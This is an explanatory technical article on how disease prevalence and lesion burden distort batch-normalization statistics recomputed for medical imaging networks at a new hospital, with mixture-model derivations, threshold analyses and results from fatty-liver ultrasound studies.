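# How disease prevalence and lesion burden distort batch-normalization statistics recomputed at a new hospital

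## Batch normalization, recalibration and why hospitals' patients differ

Many neural networks that process medical images use batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network using averages from the training images. These averages may not fit images from a hospital with different scanners. An easy fix is to recompute them on the hospital's own scans, which don't need labels. This is meant to cancel the differences between scanners, but the new averages also depend on how many of the patients were ill and how much of each image was diseased tissue. Recomputing them could therefore also remove some of the signs of disease that the network is meant to detect.

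### The layer and its stored statistics

An image network turns a scan into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image, such as an edge or a texture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed standardizing every channel before the next step of the computation. For a value x in a channel, the layer returns

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. The network learns γ and β, one pair per channel, together with its other weights, so that it can restore whatever scale and offset suit the next layer. (Working code also adds a tiny constant to the variance, to avoid dividing by zero.)

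The important detail is which values go into μ and σ. In an image network the layer pools over all the images in the batch and all the positions in the channel. For N images and a feature map of height H and width W, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, write the two quantities as

μ = (1/NHW) Σ x and σ² = (1/NHW) Σ (x − μ)²

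with both sums running over images, rows and columns. A three-dimensional scan adds slices to the sum. Eight images with a 32 × 32 feature map give 8,192 values, and out of them come a single μ and a single σ. A value from the middle of a tumour counts for exactly as much in that average as a value from the corner of the image, and all 8,192 then get the same shift and the same scaling.

During training, μ and σ change at every step because the batch changes. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image once the network was in use. When training ends, the network therefore keeps a long-run average of the means and variances, and the layer becomes a fixed linear function. A patient's scan then gets the same score regardless of which other patients are scanned that day. The source is the data used to compute the stored statistics, and the target is the hospital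 that uses the model. A frozen model is one that runs at the target with its source statistics unchanged.

### Recalibration and its assumption

Ioffe and Szegedy ended their paper by wondering whether a network might carry over to new kinds of data with "just a recomputation of the population means and variances". A year later Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, made a procedure of it and named it AdaBN:

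1. Feed unlabelled target images through the trained network.
2. At each batch-normalization layer, compute μ and σ for every channel over all those images and positions, and put them in place of the stored ones.
3. Normalize with the new numbers and pass the result on to the next layer.
4. Leave every learned weight as it was, γ and β included.

Li and colleagues hypothesized that recomputing the statistics should work because the weights store information about labels, while the statistics store information about a particular collection of images. To support this, they took photographs of the same categories from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing image search, and recorded the layer statistics of batches of 64. A linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, so the statistics do differ between collections. The test could not show whether the difference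 came from the cameras or from what was photographed, since the classifier could have used anything that shifts an average.

Later versions differ mainly in how many target images are used to compute the new statistics. AdaBN uses all of them. Nado and colleagues recompute the statistics for each batch at the moment of prediction, which they call prediction-time batch normalization, and found that 100 images gave most of the benefit. Computing the statistics once, on the first batch, and keeping them worked almost as well. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, got most of the benefit with 16 to 32 images and suggested blending old and new statistics when there are fewer. All of these methods are forms of recalibration, as are those that other papers call TTN or "BN reset". A hospital's choice among them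 determines whose scans go into the average, which could cover a year's archive or only that morning's list.

The case for recalibration is easiest to see when a scanner does something simple. Suppose the new scanner changes every value in a channel from x to ax + b, with a positive. The mean becomes aμ + b, the standard deviation becomes aσ, and

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ

The scanner no longer appears in the equation, but the right-hand side matches what the network saw in training only if μ and σ are still the source values. This means that the target hospital's patients, if scanned on the old scanner, would have to produce the same statistics as the source hospital's patients did. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, explicitly state the premise that changes in the activations come mostly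 from unwanted differences in the images and should therefore be removed. Recalibration cannot exempt changes that come from the patients.

Some of the method's best-known results come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that satisfies this assumption by construction. It consists of 50,000 ordinary photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Every corrupted version uses the same photographs, so the class proportions never change. On this benchmark, Schneider and colleagues raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 39.2% to 50.7% by recalibration alone, and all 25 networks in a popular software library improved. They reasonably named X-ray and histology among the natural uses, because a different acquisition system makes a lasting change to every image. But ImageNet-C is equivalent to imaging the old hospital's patients on a new machine, whereas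 a new hospital also has different patients.

The assumption is also fairly safe for one medical task, brain extraction (separating the brain from the skull and scalp on an MRI scan), because every scan contains a brain whether or not the patient is ill. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A generalizable brain extraction net (BEN) for multimodal MRI data*, used AdaBN as one of two adaptation steps. Without any target labels, they raised the Dice score, which measures overlap with expert outlines from 0 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.97 when moving from one magnetic field strength to another.

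Recalibration helps much less when a batch mixes different kinds of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions together, it lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, point out that a hospital that feeds several scanners into one archive is in much the same position. Recalibration can also do harm when there is nothing to correct. On ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs that imitates the original one, Nado and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found that this sort of loss fades as the batch grows, which suggests that it comes more from noise in the estimates than from anything systematic. A larger batch does not correct for a difference in patients, however, because it only makes the estimate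 of that difference more precise.

### Prevalence, lesion burden and case mix

Prevalence is the share of patients or images in a set that have the disease. Lesion burden is the share of an image, volume or slide that is diseased tissue. Prevalence, lesion burden and severity together make up the case mix.

If a tumour detector's batch-normalization statistics were recomputed at a screening programme, a referral cancer centre and a surgical ward, they would differ even if all three shared one scanner, because the patients differ. A screening programme invites people without symptoms, so nearly all of them are healthy, and the cancers it finds tend to be small. A referral cancer centre sees people whom another doctor already suspects of having cancer, so prevalence is far higher. On a surgical ward, practically everyone has the disease, often extensively, and some scans show the aftermath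 of an operation.

Vianna and colleagues trained on ultrasound images from a referral setting, a liver transplantation centre where the patients were suspected of having fatty liver disease. Of the 199 patients, 142 (71%) had the disease, but they accounted for 84% of the images because they contributed about 45 images each, compared with about 21 for the other patients. The 84% is the relevant figure for batch normalization, which pools images without regard to patient. The target was a public dataset from another institution, with 550 images from 55 patients, and 69% of those images showed fatty liver. This 15-point gap was an unplanned result of the choice of hospitals.

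The scanners differed too. The source images came from seven ultrasound devices with varying settings, while the target images came from one. All 55 target patients had a diagnosis of obesity, which affects how ultrasound travels through the body. This changes the image in much the same way as a different scanner would, so patient differences can't always be clearly separated from scanner differences.

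Lesion burden is confounded with the scanner in the same way. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared twenty adaptation methods across seven kinds of imaging in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*. Their two liver CT datasets differ in contrast phase, reconstruction kernel (the filter that sets how sharp or smooth the image looks), lesion burden and institution. The pair is therefore a realistic test of adaptation as a whole, but we can't tell whether a gain or loss on it comes from the scanners or the patients.

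Researchers also set the case mix, sometimes just by cleaning the data. For their colorectal pathology images, the same group discarded background patches with less than 1% tumour tissue. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's outlines to fill its pool of twenty adaptation images with slices that contained the structure of interest. A hospital without such labels cannot select slices this way, and its incoming scans will include many slices without that structure.

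Acquisition shift is a change in images caused by the scanner, protocol or staining rather than by the patients. For example, healthy and fatty livers both look different on a new scanner. This changes p(x|y), the distribution of images x within each diagnosis y. Label shift is a change in how common each diagnosis is, p(y), while p(x|y) stays the same.

Schneider and colleagues justify recalibration under covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y|x), the chance of disease given the image, does not. Label shift breaks this condition. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given an image are the odds in the population multiplied by how many times as likely an ill patient is as a healthy one to produce that image. If an ill patient is nine times as likely to produce it, the chance of disease is 90% where half the patients are ill. Where one in ten is ill, the chance is only 50%, because the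 odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1.

Pure label shift, in which hospitals differ only in the proportion of patients in each class, is somewhat idealized. Tumours on a surgical ward are larger than those in a screening programme, so images within the diseased class differ too, even with the same scanner. The term "case mix" also covers these differences within a class.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy. Suppose a cancer detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme, 10 of whom have cancer, it detects 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags about 50 healthy people, who are sent for further tests. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 900 of whom have cancer, it detects 810 and raises 5 false alarms. Label shift alone changes these counts but not the sensitivity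 or specificity of a frozen model, because each rate is calculated within one class and each image keeps its score.

Recalibration removes this protection. A scan's score now depends on the other scans used to compute μ and σ, a dependence that Ioffe and Szegedy stored the statistics to avoid. A change in prevalence can then alter sensitivity and specificity themselves.

### Which networks are affected

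Recalibration can only replace statistics that a network has stored, so it doesn't apply to instance, layer or group normalization, which compute a new mean and variance from each image. Instance normalization computes them for each channel separately, layer normalization over all the channels together, and group normalization over subsets of channels. With these methods, one patient's scan can't affect another's score, although instance normalization still depends on how much of the image a lesion fills.

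Many current medical networks use instance normalization and therefore avoid the problem. nnU-Net, a self-configuring framework that is the usual baseline for outlining organs and tumours, uses it by default. Joshi and colleagues switched nnU-Net to batch normalization to compare recalibration methods on breast MRI tumours. Recalibrating on one scan at a time lowered the Dice score from 0.625 to 0.519 on one target dataset and from 0.659 to 0.628 on another, which they attributed to a single image being too little to estimate the statistics from. In *UNISELF*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) chose instance normalization at test time for their multiple sclerosis network because stored batch statistics come from the training domain and may not suit another. They also note that batch normalization remains widespread in networks for multiple sclerosis lesions.

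Batch normalization also remains common in small, fast classifiers, which very large models have not made obsolete. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) worked with large pathology models that recognize dividing cells reliably on unfamiliar scanners but process 68 to 287 times fewer cells per second than a ResNet-18. A whole slide holds thousands of candidate cells, so it makes sense to train a small network to imitate the large one. If the small network is a ResNet-18, it uses batch normalization. Gao and colleagues applied AdaBN to such networks on each of three scanners in turn, and accuracy improved without changes to any learned weights. Their other small network, ConvNeXt-T, uses layer normalization, so it has no batch-normalization statistics to recalibrate.

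Gu and colleagues built a system in which a language model chooses from a set of standard tools to adapt an existing network to a new hospital. One of these tools is "BN reset", available only when the network has batch-normalization layers. In their ten segmentation transfers without target labels, applying BN reset to all ten made more than half of them worse, as did each of the three other label-free methods they tried. The system, which could decline to adapt, accepted a changed model in two of the ten transfers and made no update in the other eight.

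## How disease enters a channel's mean and variance

A short calculation shows how much a channel's mean and variance depend on the share of patients who are ill.

### A channel as a mixture

Suppose that a channel produces one value per patient. Healthy patients' values have mean m0, ill patients' values have mean m1, and the values in each group have variance s² around their own mean. Let Δ = m1 − m0 be the gap between the groups, and let π be the share of values that come from disease. The overall mean is then

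μ = (1 − π)m0 + πm1 = m0 + πΔ

The variance has two parts. Values vary within each group, which contributes s². The group means also lie apart, with the diseased mean (1 − π)Δ above the overall mean and the healthy mean πΔ below it. Averaging the squares of those distances, weighted by the size of each group, gives π(1 − π)²Δ² + (1 − π)π²Δ², which simplifies to π(1 − π)Δ². The total is

σ² = s² + π(1 − π)Δ²

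The mean therefore moves in proportion to π. The variance peaks when half the values come from disease, and it is the same at 10% as at 90%. (If ill patients vary more than healthy ones, s² becomes a weighted average of the two variances, which also depends on π.)

In a real feature map, π is a fraction of positions, not of patients. If a channel responds only inside lesions, π is the prevalence multiplied by the average lesion burden of the ill patients. If half the patients are ill and lesions fill 4% of their images, π is 2%. The examples below use one value per patient, so π equals the prevalence.

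When prevalence changes from πS at the source to πT at the target, the mean moves by (πT − πS)Δ. This shift should be judged relative to s, the standard deviation within a group. A channel that responds equally to healthy and ill patients has Δ = 0, so prevalence does not affect it. In a channel where the groups lie four standard deviations apart, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% moves the mean by 1.6 standard deviations. The 15-point gap between Vianna and colleagues' two ultrasound collections would move the mean of such a channel by 0.6 standard deviations. Prevalence thus has the largest effect on the channels most useful for diagnosis.

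### Two hospitals with the same statistics

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) uses two normal distributions, with means −2 and +2 and variance 1 each, to show how recalibration can fail. Here, the first represents a channel's values in healthy patients and the second its values in diseased patients. Half the patients at the source hospital are diseased, so the channel has mean 0 and variance 5 there, and the network classifies patients with values above 0 as diseased.

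Hospital A has the same scanner as the source, but only 10% of its patients are ill. Hospital B has the source's prevalence, but its scanner turns every value x into 0.699x − 1.6. To compare values before and after recalibration on the source's scale, we can write the correction as

x̃ = (σS/σT)(x − μT) + μS

where S and T stand for source and target. At both hospitals this comes to x̃ = 1.43(x + 1.6), because both have the same mean and variance.

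| | Source | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Channel mean | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Channel variance | 5 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Healthy mean, frozen model | −2 | −2 | −3.00 |
| Diseased mean, frozen model | +2 | +2 | −0.20 |
| Healthy mean, recalibrated | – | −0.57 | −2 |
| Diseased mean, recalibrated | – | +5.15 | +2 |

At Hospital B, the frozen model fails because most ill patients now have values below 0. Recalibration returns both groups to exactly where they were at the source. At Hospital A, the frozen model works, but recalibration shifts the healthy patients up and puts about a third of them above the cut-off.

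Nearly all of the harm at Hospital A comes from the mean. In Burns and Steinhardt's own version, seven eighths of the target cases belong to the lower group, so the overall mean is −1.5. Restoring the mean to 0 moves that group's centre from −2 to −0.5. Correcting the variance as well does not change accuracy here, because it stretches the values around the cut-off at 0, so no value crosses it.

The groups in a mixture can also be subgroups of a single class. Burns and Steinhardt consider two such subgroups, centred at −9 and −1, with the cut-off again at 0. If the subgroup at −9 grows from half of the class to three quarters, the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Recalibrating on that class alone then moves the subgroup at −1 to about +1.9, on the wrong side of the cut-off. The same could happen at a hospital with the source's prevalence but a different mix of ages or disease types.

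### Two equations and three unknowns

For a scanner with any gain a and offset b, the target's statistics are

μT = a(m0 + πΔ) + b and σT² = a²[s² + π(1 − π)Δ²]

Labelled source data give m0, Δ and s². That leaves a, b and π unknown, with only two equations to find them. Whatever prevalence we guess, we can solve for a scanner that fits it:

a = σT/√(s² + π(1 − π)Δ²) and b = μT − a(m0 + πΔ)

All of the following combinations produce a mean of −1.6 and a variance of 2.44.

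| Prevalence | Gain a | Offset b |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.56 | +1.52 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.78 | −0.82 |
| 50% | 0.70 | −1.60 |
| 90% | 1.00 | −3.20 |
| 100% | 1.56 | −4.72 |

Recalibration effectively assumes the row with the source's prevalence, here 50%, and removes the scanner difference in that row. This correction is perfect if the new hospital has the same prevalence. Otherwise, it removes a nonexistent scanner difference or the wrong amount of a real one.

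More scans or channels would not show which row is right. All channels share the same prevalence, but the scanner can affect each one differently, so 100 channels give 200 equations for 201 unknowns.

Correlations between channels contain further information about prevalence, because a positive gain and an offset leave them unchanged. If two channels both behave as in the example and vary independently within each group, their correlation is 0.8 when half the patients are ill and 0.59 when either 10% or 90% are. The correlation alone therefore would not identify the prevalence. Batch normalization also treats each channel separately and stores no correlations.

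### What skewness could add

Hospitals A and B have the same mean and variance, but their distributions have different shapes. Hospital B has two equal humps. Hospital A has a large hump with a small one to its right. Skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³, measures this lopsidedness. If each group is symmetric, the skewness of the mixture is

π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)Δ³/σ³

with σ calculated before the scanner acts. This comes to about 1.2 at Hospital A and 0 at Hospital B. A positive gain and an offset do not change it, so here skewness distinguishes a change in patients from a change in scanner.

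To estimate prevalence from skewness, a hospital would also need to know the shape of the healthy group's distribution, because healthy values can be skewed without any disease. It would need to know the gap between the healthy and ill groups relative to the spread within each, and this gap may be smaller where the disease is milder. The scanner would also have to act as a simple gain and offset, because one that brightens dark areas more than light ones changes the skewness by itself.

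Even with all of that known, more than one prevalence can produce the same skewness. In this example, prevalences of 6% and 10% both give 1.21, and prevalences of 0% and 50% both give 0. The fourth moment, which reflects how heavy the tails are, would separate these cases, but higher moments are noisier to estimate, and the thousands of positions from one patient are not independent observations. Patients known to be healthy would provide more direct evidence, because π = 0 for them and the two equations then determine the scanner's effect.

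### Matching whole distributions

When prevalence differs, matching source and target features more closely can make the problem worse. Many adaptation methods try to match the entire distribution, including the shape that the mean and variance leave out, by retraining the network until source and target features look alike.

To see why, suppose a feature works equally well at both hospitals, with distribution P0 in healthy patients and P1 in ill ones. The overall distributions at the two hospitals then differ by

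(πS − πT)(P1 − P0)

The difference between the overall distributions is zero only if the prevalences are equal or if P1 = P0, which would make the feature useless for diagnosis. If neither condition holds, a method that forces the overall distributions to match has to change the feature's distribution within at least one class.

If the features have identical distributions at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them calls the same share of patients ill at both. When 50% of patients are ill at the source and 10% at the target, its error rates at the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, a classifier that makes no mistakes at the source calls half of the target's patients ill, so it is wrong about at least 40% of them.

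Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result that also covers imperfect matches. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the diagnoses Y differ between hospitals by at least as much as the features Z do, the two error rates ε satisfy

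εS + εT ≥ ½[d(YS, YT) − d(ZS, ZT)]²

Making the features more alike shrinks d(ZS, ZT) and raises the minimum error. When the prevalences are 50% and 10% and the features match perfectly, the formula gives a minimum error of about 7 percentage points, far below the 40 from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes.

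Recalibration matches only two moments per channel, so the 40-point minimum does not strictly apply to it. It still performs badly at Hospital A, with a 31% error. Adding the 2% error at the source gives a total of 33 points, compared with less than 5 for the frozen model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognize handwritten and photographed digits while making the features of two datasets indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. The datasets contain the ten digits in different proportions, so the fall fits the theory, but from these curves alone, other differences between the datasets could also have caused it.

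Matching the two distributions can also fail when prevalence is equal. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and cases above −½ are positive. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and cases below 1½ are positive. Half the cases in each dataset are positive. Subtracting each dataset's own mean, as batch normalization does, makes the two distributions identical, but the positive cases are in the upper half at the source and the lower half at the target. A classifier that was perfect at the source then gets every target case wrong. Without recalibration, it would have called every target case positive and got half of them right. Something similar could happen with a liver tumour that is brighter than its surroundings in one contrast phase and darker in another.

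Johansson and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They argue that requiring features to have the same distribution everywhere is too strict, and give examples in which training on the source alone works better. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) applies this reasoning to counting objects in images, and concludes that adaptation should preserve differences in object density between image collections. Lesion burden is a similar quantity, since a hospital whose patients have more diseased tissue should produce different overall statistics.

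### Matching after reweighting

If we knew the target's prevalence, we could reweight the source to match it before comparing the two. Each source case would get a weight equal to its class's share of cases at the target divided by that class's share at the source. If prevalence is 50% at the source and 10% at the target, ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy patients get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Any remaining difference between the weighted source and the target must come from something other than prevalence.

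In the two-hospital example, weighting the source to Hospital A's prevalence gives a mean of −1.6 and a variance of 2.44. These equal Hospital A's own statistics, so no correction is needed. For Hospital B, the weights are all 1, and we apply the full correction.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that if the feature distribution within each class is the same at both hospitals, the target's overall feature distribution must equal that of the weighted source. The converse holds only under further conditions. It holds, for example, if each class occupies its own region of feature space, and that region is the same at both hospitals, so that a perfect classifier exists.

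For less ideal cases, they prove an upper limit on how far apart the source and target distributions can be within each class. The limit depends on the classifier's errors and on how closely the weighted source matches the target overall. It is also divided by the share of the rarest class at the target, so a prevalence of 1% multiplies it by 100. When the disease is rare, a good overall match therefore guarantees very little about the ill patients, because they contribute little to the overall distribution.

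An earlier theorem covers the case where the prevalence is unknown. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, studied the case where class proportions change and the features within each class also shift and stretch, which is close to the situation of a new hospital with a new scanner. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, then proved that matching the weighted source distribution to the target recovers the prevalence and also matches the distributions within each class, if the features distinguish the classes and the changes in different classes cannot cancel each other out. Their result uses whole distributions, so it does not contradict the two-equation argument. But without target labels, a hospital can't directly check whether the changes cancel.

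### A simulation with both kinds of change

In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested matching with and without reweighting on simulated data. SCM II is the simulation that combines a shift in the features with a change in prevalence (SCM stands for structural causal model, a set of equations for generating data). It has eleven labelled sources and one unlabelled target, with 1,000 cases in each. Each case has nine features, and positive cases average 0.2 higher than negative ones on every feature, with random noise of standard deviation 0.25.

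Each dataset represents a hospital, and the positive cases represent ill patients. The scanner adds an offset to six of the features, and this offset varies by feature and hospital. At the target hospital, the offsets are +2 or −2, eight times the noise. The other three features behave the same at every hospital. Prevalence is 50% at every source hospital and 10% at the target.

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of training a linear classifier. Domain invariant projection (DIP) searches for features that predict the diagnosis at one source and have the same overall distribution there and at the target. IW-DIP does the same after reweighting the source data to match the target's estimated prevalence. The accuracies below are averages over ten simulated datasets.

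| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.5% | 57.4% |
| DIP | 84.5% | 62.0% |
| IW-DIP | 71.1% | 92.1% |
| Training on target labels | 69.4% | 92.9% |

The mixture formula closely predicts DIP's measured accuracy of 62.0%. If values within each group are normally distributed, an accuracy of 84.5% at a balanced source corresponds to a gap between the groups of about 2.03 within-group standard deviations, with the cut-off halfway. If DIP makes the overall means equal, the target's mean falls on that cut-off. With 10% of patients ill, the healthy group is then centred only 0.2 standard deviations below the cut-off and the ill group 1.8 above it. The classifier therefore gets 58% of healthy patients and 97% of ill ones right, or 61.9% of all patients.

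IW-DIP's 92.1% is only about two points higher than the score from calling everyone healthy. A related method, IW-CIP, scored 90.4% at the target but only 50.3% at the balanced source, which suggests that it was calling nearly everyone healthy. IW-DIP scored 71.1% at the source, so it could still tell the groups apart, and both its scores were close to those of the classifier trained on target labels.

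A companion simulation, SCM I, keeps prevalence at 50% and shifts all ten features. There, DIP raised target accuracy from 56.1% to 87.6%, close to the 89.0% from training on target labels. This agrees with Chen and Bühlmann (2021), who proved in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* that DIP has a low target error in linear models where the diagnosis causes the features, provided that the class proportions stay the same.

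These simulations test only the principle behind recalibration, because DIP trains a new classifier and recalibration keeps the old one. They also make reweighting look easier than it would be at a real hospital. IW-DIP estimated the target's prevalence from features that were stable across the eleven labelled sources, and SCM II was designed to have three such features. In SCM I, which had none, IW-DIP reached only 54.3%, compared with 87.6% for DIP without reweighting.

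## All-healthy and mostly diseased batches: how the decision threshold moves

Recalibration makes the batch average the reference point for every patient in the batch. In an example from Burns and Steinhardt, a network has learned that green is a sign of frogs. If a new camera makes every photograph greener, a slightly green photograph is no longer evidence of a frog, so it makes sense to compare it with the new average. But if the photographs are greener because more of them show frogs, comparing them with the average makes the frogs look ordinary. In a hospital, this happens to whichever group makes up most of the batch, healthy or ill.

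### Where the threshold ends up

In the two-hospital example, a channel's values are normally distributed with variance 1, around −2 in healthy patients and +2 in ill ones, and the threshold is 0. Suppose the target uses the same scanner, so there is nothing to correct, and a share π of the batch is ill. The batch mean is then 4π − 2. Recalibration moves this mean to 0, which is also where the threshold is, so the model now calls patients ill if their original value is above 4π − 2. In effect, the threshold has moved to the batch mean. This gives

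specificity = Φ(4π) and sensitivity = Φ(4 − 4π)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The frozen model's sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(2) = 97.7% at any prevalence.

| Prevalence in the batch | Threshold after recalibration | Specificity | Sensitivity | Threshold with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0 | 50.0% | – | call no one ill |
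| 5% | −1.8 | 57.9% | >99.9% | +0.74 |
| 12.5% | −1.5 | 69.1% | >99.9% | +0.49 |
| 25% | −1.0 | 84.1% | 99.9% | +0.27 |
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 |
| 75% | +1.0 | 99.9% | 84.1% | −0.27 |
| 87.5% | +1.5 | >99.9% | 69.1% | −0.49 |
| 95% | +1.8 | >99.9% | 57.9% | −0.74 |
| 100% | +2.0 | – | 50.0% | call everyone ill |

The 12.5% row is Burns and Steinhardt's case, in which the share of healthy patients with a false alarm rises from 2% to 31%.

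At a clinic where 50 of 1,000 people are ill, the frozen model detects 49 of them and raises 22 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, is 69%. The recalibrated model detects all 50 but raises 400 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 11%.

If everyone in the batch is healthy, half of them get a positive result, because subtracting the batch mean puts the middle of the healthy group on the threshold. A wider separation between healthy and ill patients would not help. Recalibration also stretches the values by a factor of 2.24, because the standard deviation is 2.24 at the source but only 1 in the all-healthy batch. This puts many of the false positives well above the threshold, with about 19% of the healthy patients above +2, the average for ill patients at the source.

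In a mostly diseased batch, the errors are missed cases. On a ward where 950 of 1,000 patients are ill, the frozen model misses 22 of them and the recalibrated model misses 400. If everyone is ill, the recalibrated model misses half. In this example, the channel cannot be used to tell an all-healthy batch from an all-ill batch after recalibration, because both are normal distributions that end up with the same mean and variance.

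Extreme batches can also occur by chance if a hospital recalibrates on each batch as it arrives. At 5% prevalence, 36% of batches of 20 patients contain nobody who is ill. A patient's result can therefore depend on who else is in the batch. For example, a value of −1 is positive in a batch with 5% prevalence, where the threshold is about −1.8, but negative in a batch where half the patients are ill.

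### The contrast with Bayes' rule

When disease is rare, Bayes' rule requires stronger evidence for a positive result, so the decision threshold should rise. In this channel, an ill patient is e^(4x) times as likely as a healthy one to produce the value x. When 5% of patients are ill, the odds of disease before the scan are 1 to 19, so disease is more likely than not only if e^(4x) is greater than 19, which means x must be above 0.74. Recalibration instead lowers the threshold to −1.8.

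The most accurate threshold, +0.74, isn't necessarily the best one for patients. Its sensitivity is only 90%, and a screening programme may prefer more false alarms to more missed cancers. At 5% prevalence, the frozen threshold of 0 is best if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while −1.8 is best only if a missed case is about 25,000 times as bad.

At 95% prevalence, the odds of disease before the scan are 19 to 1. The most accurate threshold falls to −0.74, because weak evidence is then enough to diagnose disease. Recalibration instead raises the model's threshold to +1.8, so the model classifies patients as healthy when they are very probably ill.

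### Fatty liver when only the case mix changes

Vianna and colleagues tested this on ultrasound images of fatty liver. The disease usually affects much of the organ, so it is closer to the one-value-per-patient example than a small tumour would be. They trained a ResNet-18 on 7,529 images from the liver transplantation centre, 84% of which showed fatty liver. Each patient's correct diagnosis came from a biopsy.

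In one experiment, the test images came from the same hospital as the training images and only the proportion with fatty liver changed. The table shows the accuracy of the frozen and recalibrated networks. The last column gives the recalibrated network's predicted accuracy, assuming a single normally distributed channel, the frozen network's sensitivity and specificity, and a source prevalence of 84%.

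| Fatty livers in the batch | Frozen | Recalibrated | Predicted from one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (original mix) | 82.3% | 83.1% | no change |
| 50% | 71.9% | 67.2% | 63% |
| 100% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 85% |
| 0% | 51.6% | 21.9% | 15% |

The frozen network's accuracy varies widely between batches only because it recognizes fatty livers better than healthy ones. Its 71.9% on the balanced batch is exactly halfway between 92.2% and 51.6%, as we would expect if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. For the recalibrated network, the halfway point is 53.2%, well below its 67.2% on the balanced batch, so its sensitivity and specificity changed with the batch.

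When every liver was healthy, the recalibrated network called 78% of the images fatty, much worse than the 50% in the earlier example. This is probably because the source was unbalanced. When 84% of the source images show disease, the source average is on the diseased side of the threshold, and recalibration moves an all-healthy batch to that average. When every liver was fatty, the recalibrated network called 84% of the images fatty. The frozen network distinguished the two batches far better, calling 48% of the images fatty in the healthy batch and 92% in the fatty one.

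The test sets were probably small. All six accuracies for the altered mixes are multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which suggests 64 images per set. If so, the loss on the balanced batch is three images and could easily be chance, but the loss on healthy livers is 19 images, which is much harder to explain by chance. The match with the one-channel predictions suggests that the shift in the average explains most of the loss, although a real network has many channels and layers.

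### Fatty liver at a second hospital

Vianna and colleagues also tested the network on the 550 images from the second hospital, recalibrating it on the whole test set at once. In some runs, they made the acquisition shift larger by adding speckle noise, the grainy texture typical of ultrasound, at four severity levels.

| Fatty livers in the batch | Frozen, no added noise | Recalibrated, no added noise | Frozen, heaviest noise | Recalibrated, heaviest noise |
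|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (natural mix) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 72.2% | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| 0% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| 100% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

Recalibration gained 5.6 points at the natural mix. Without added noise, it lost 11.9 points when all the livers were healthy and 24.0 when all were fatty. Recalibration would have looked like a clear improvement if it had been evaluated only at the natural mix.

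With added noise, recalibration gained between 2.8 and 9.9 points over the frozen network on the all-healthy batch, mostly because the frozen network got worse. The frozen network's accuracy on healthy livers fell from 34.6% to 15.9%, while the recalibrated network's stayed between 23% and 27% at all noise levels. The gain therefore may not show that the benefit of correcting the image outweighs the harm from the case mix. Recalibration still lost accuracy on the all-fatty batch at every noise level.

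The recalibrated network classified between 72% and 77% of the images as fatty in every one of these single-class batches, with or without noise and whether the livers were all fatty or all healthy. At the heaviest noise level, the figure was 74% in both cases, very close to the theoretical result that all-healthy and all-ill batches become indistinguishable. The frozen network was no better at that noise level, classifying 84% of healthy livers and 80% of fatty livers as fatty. Hybrid-TTN, the paper's own method, replaces the statistics of only some channels and avoids much of the loss of accuracy on healthy livers.

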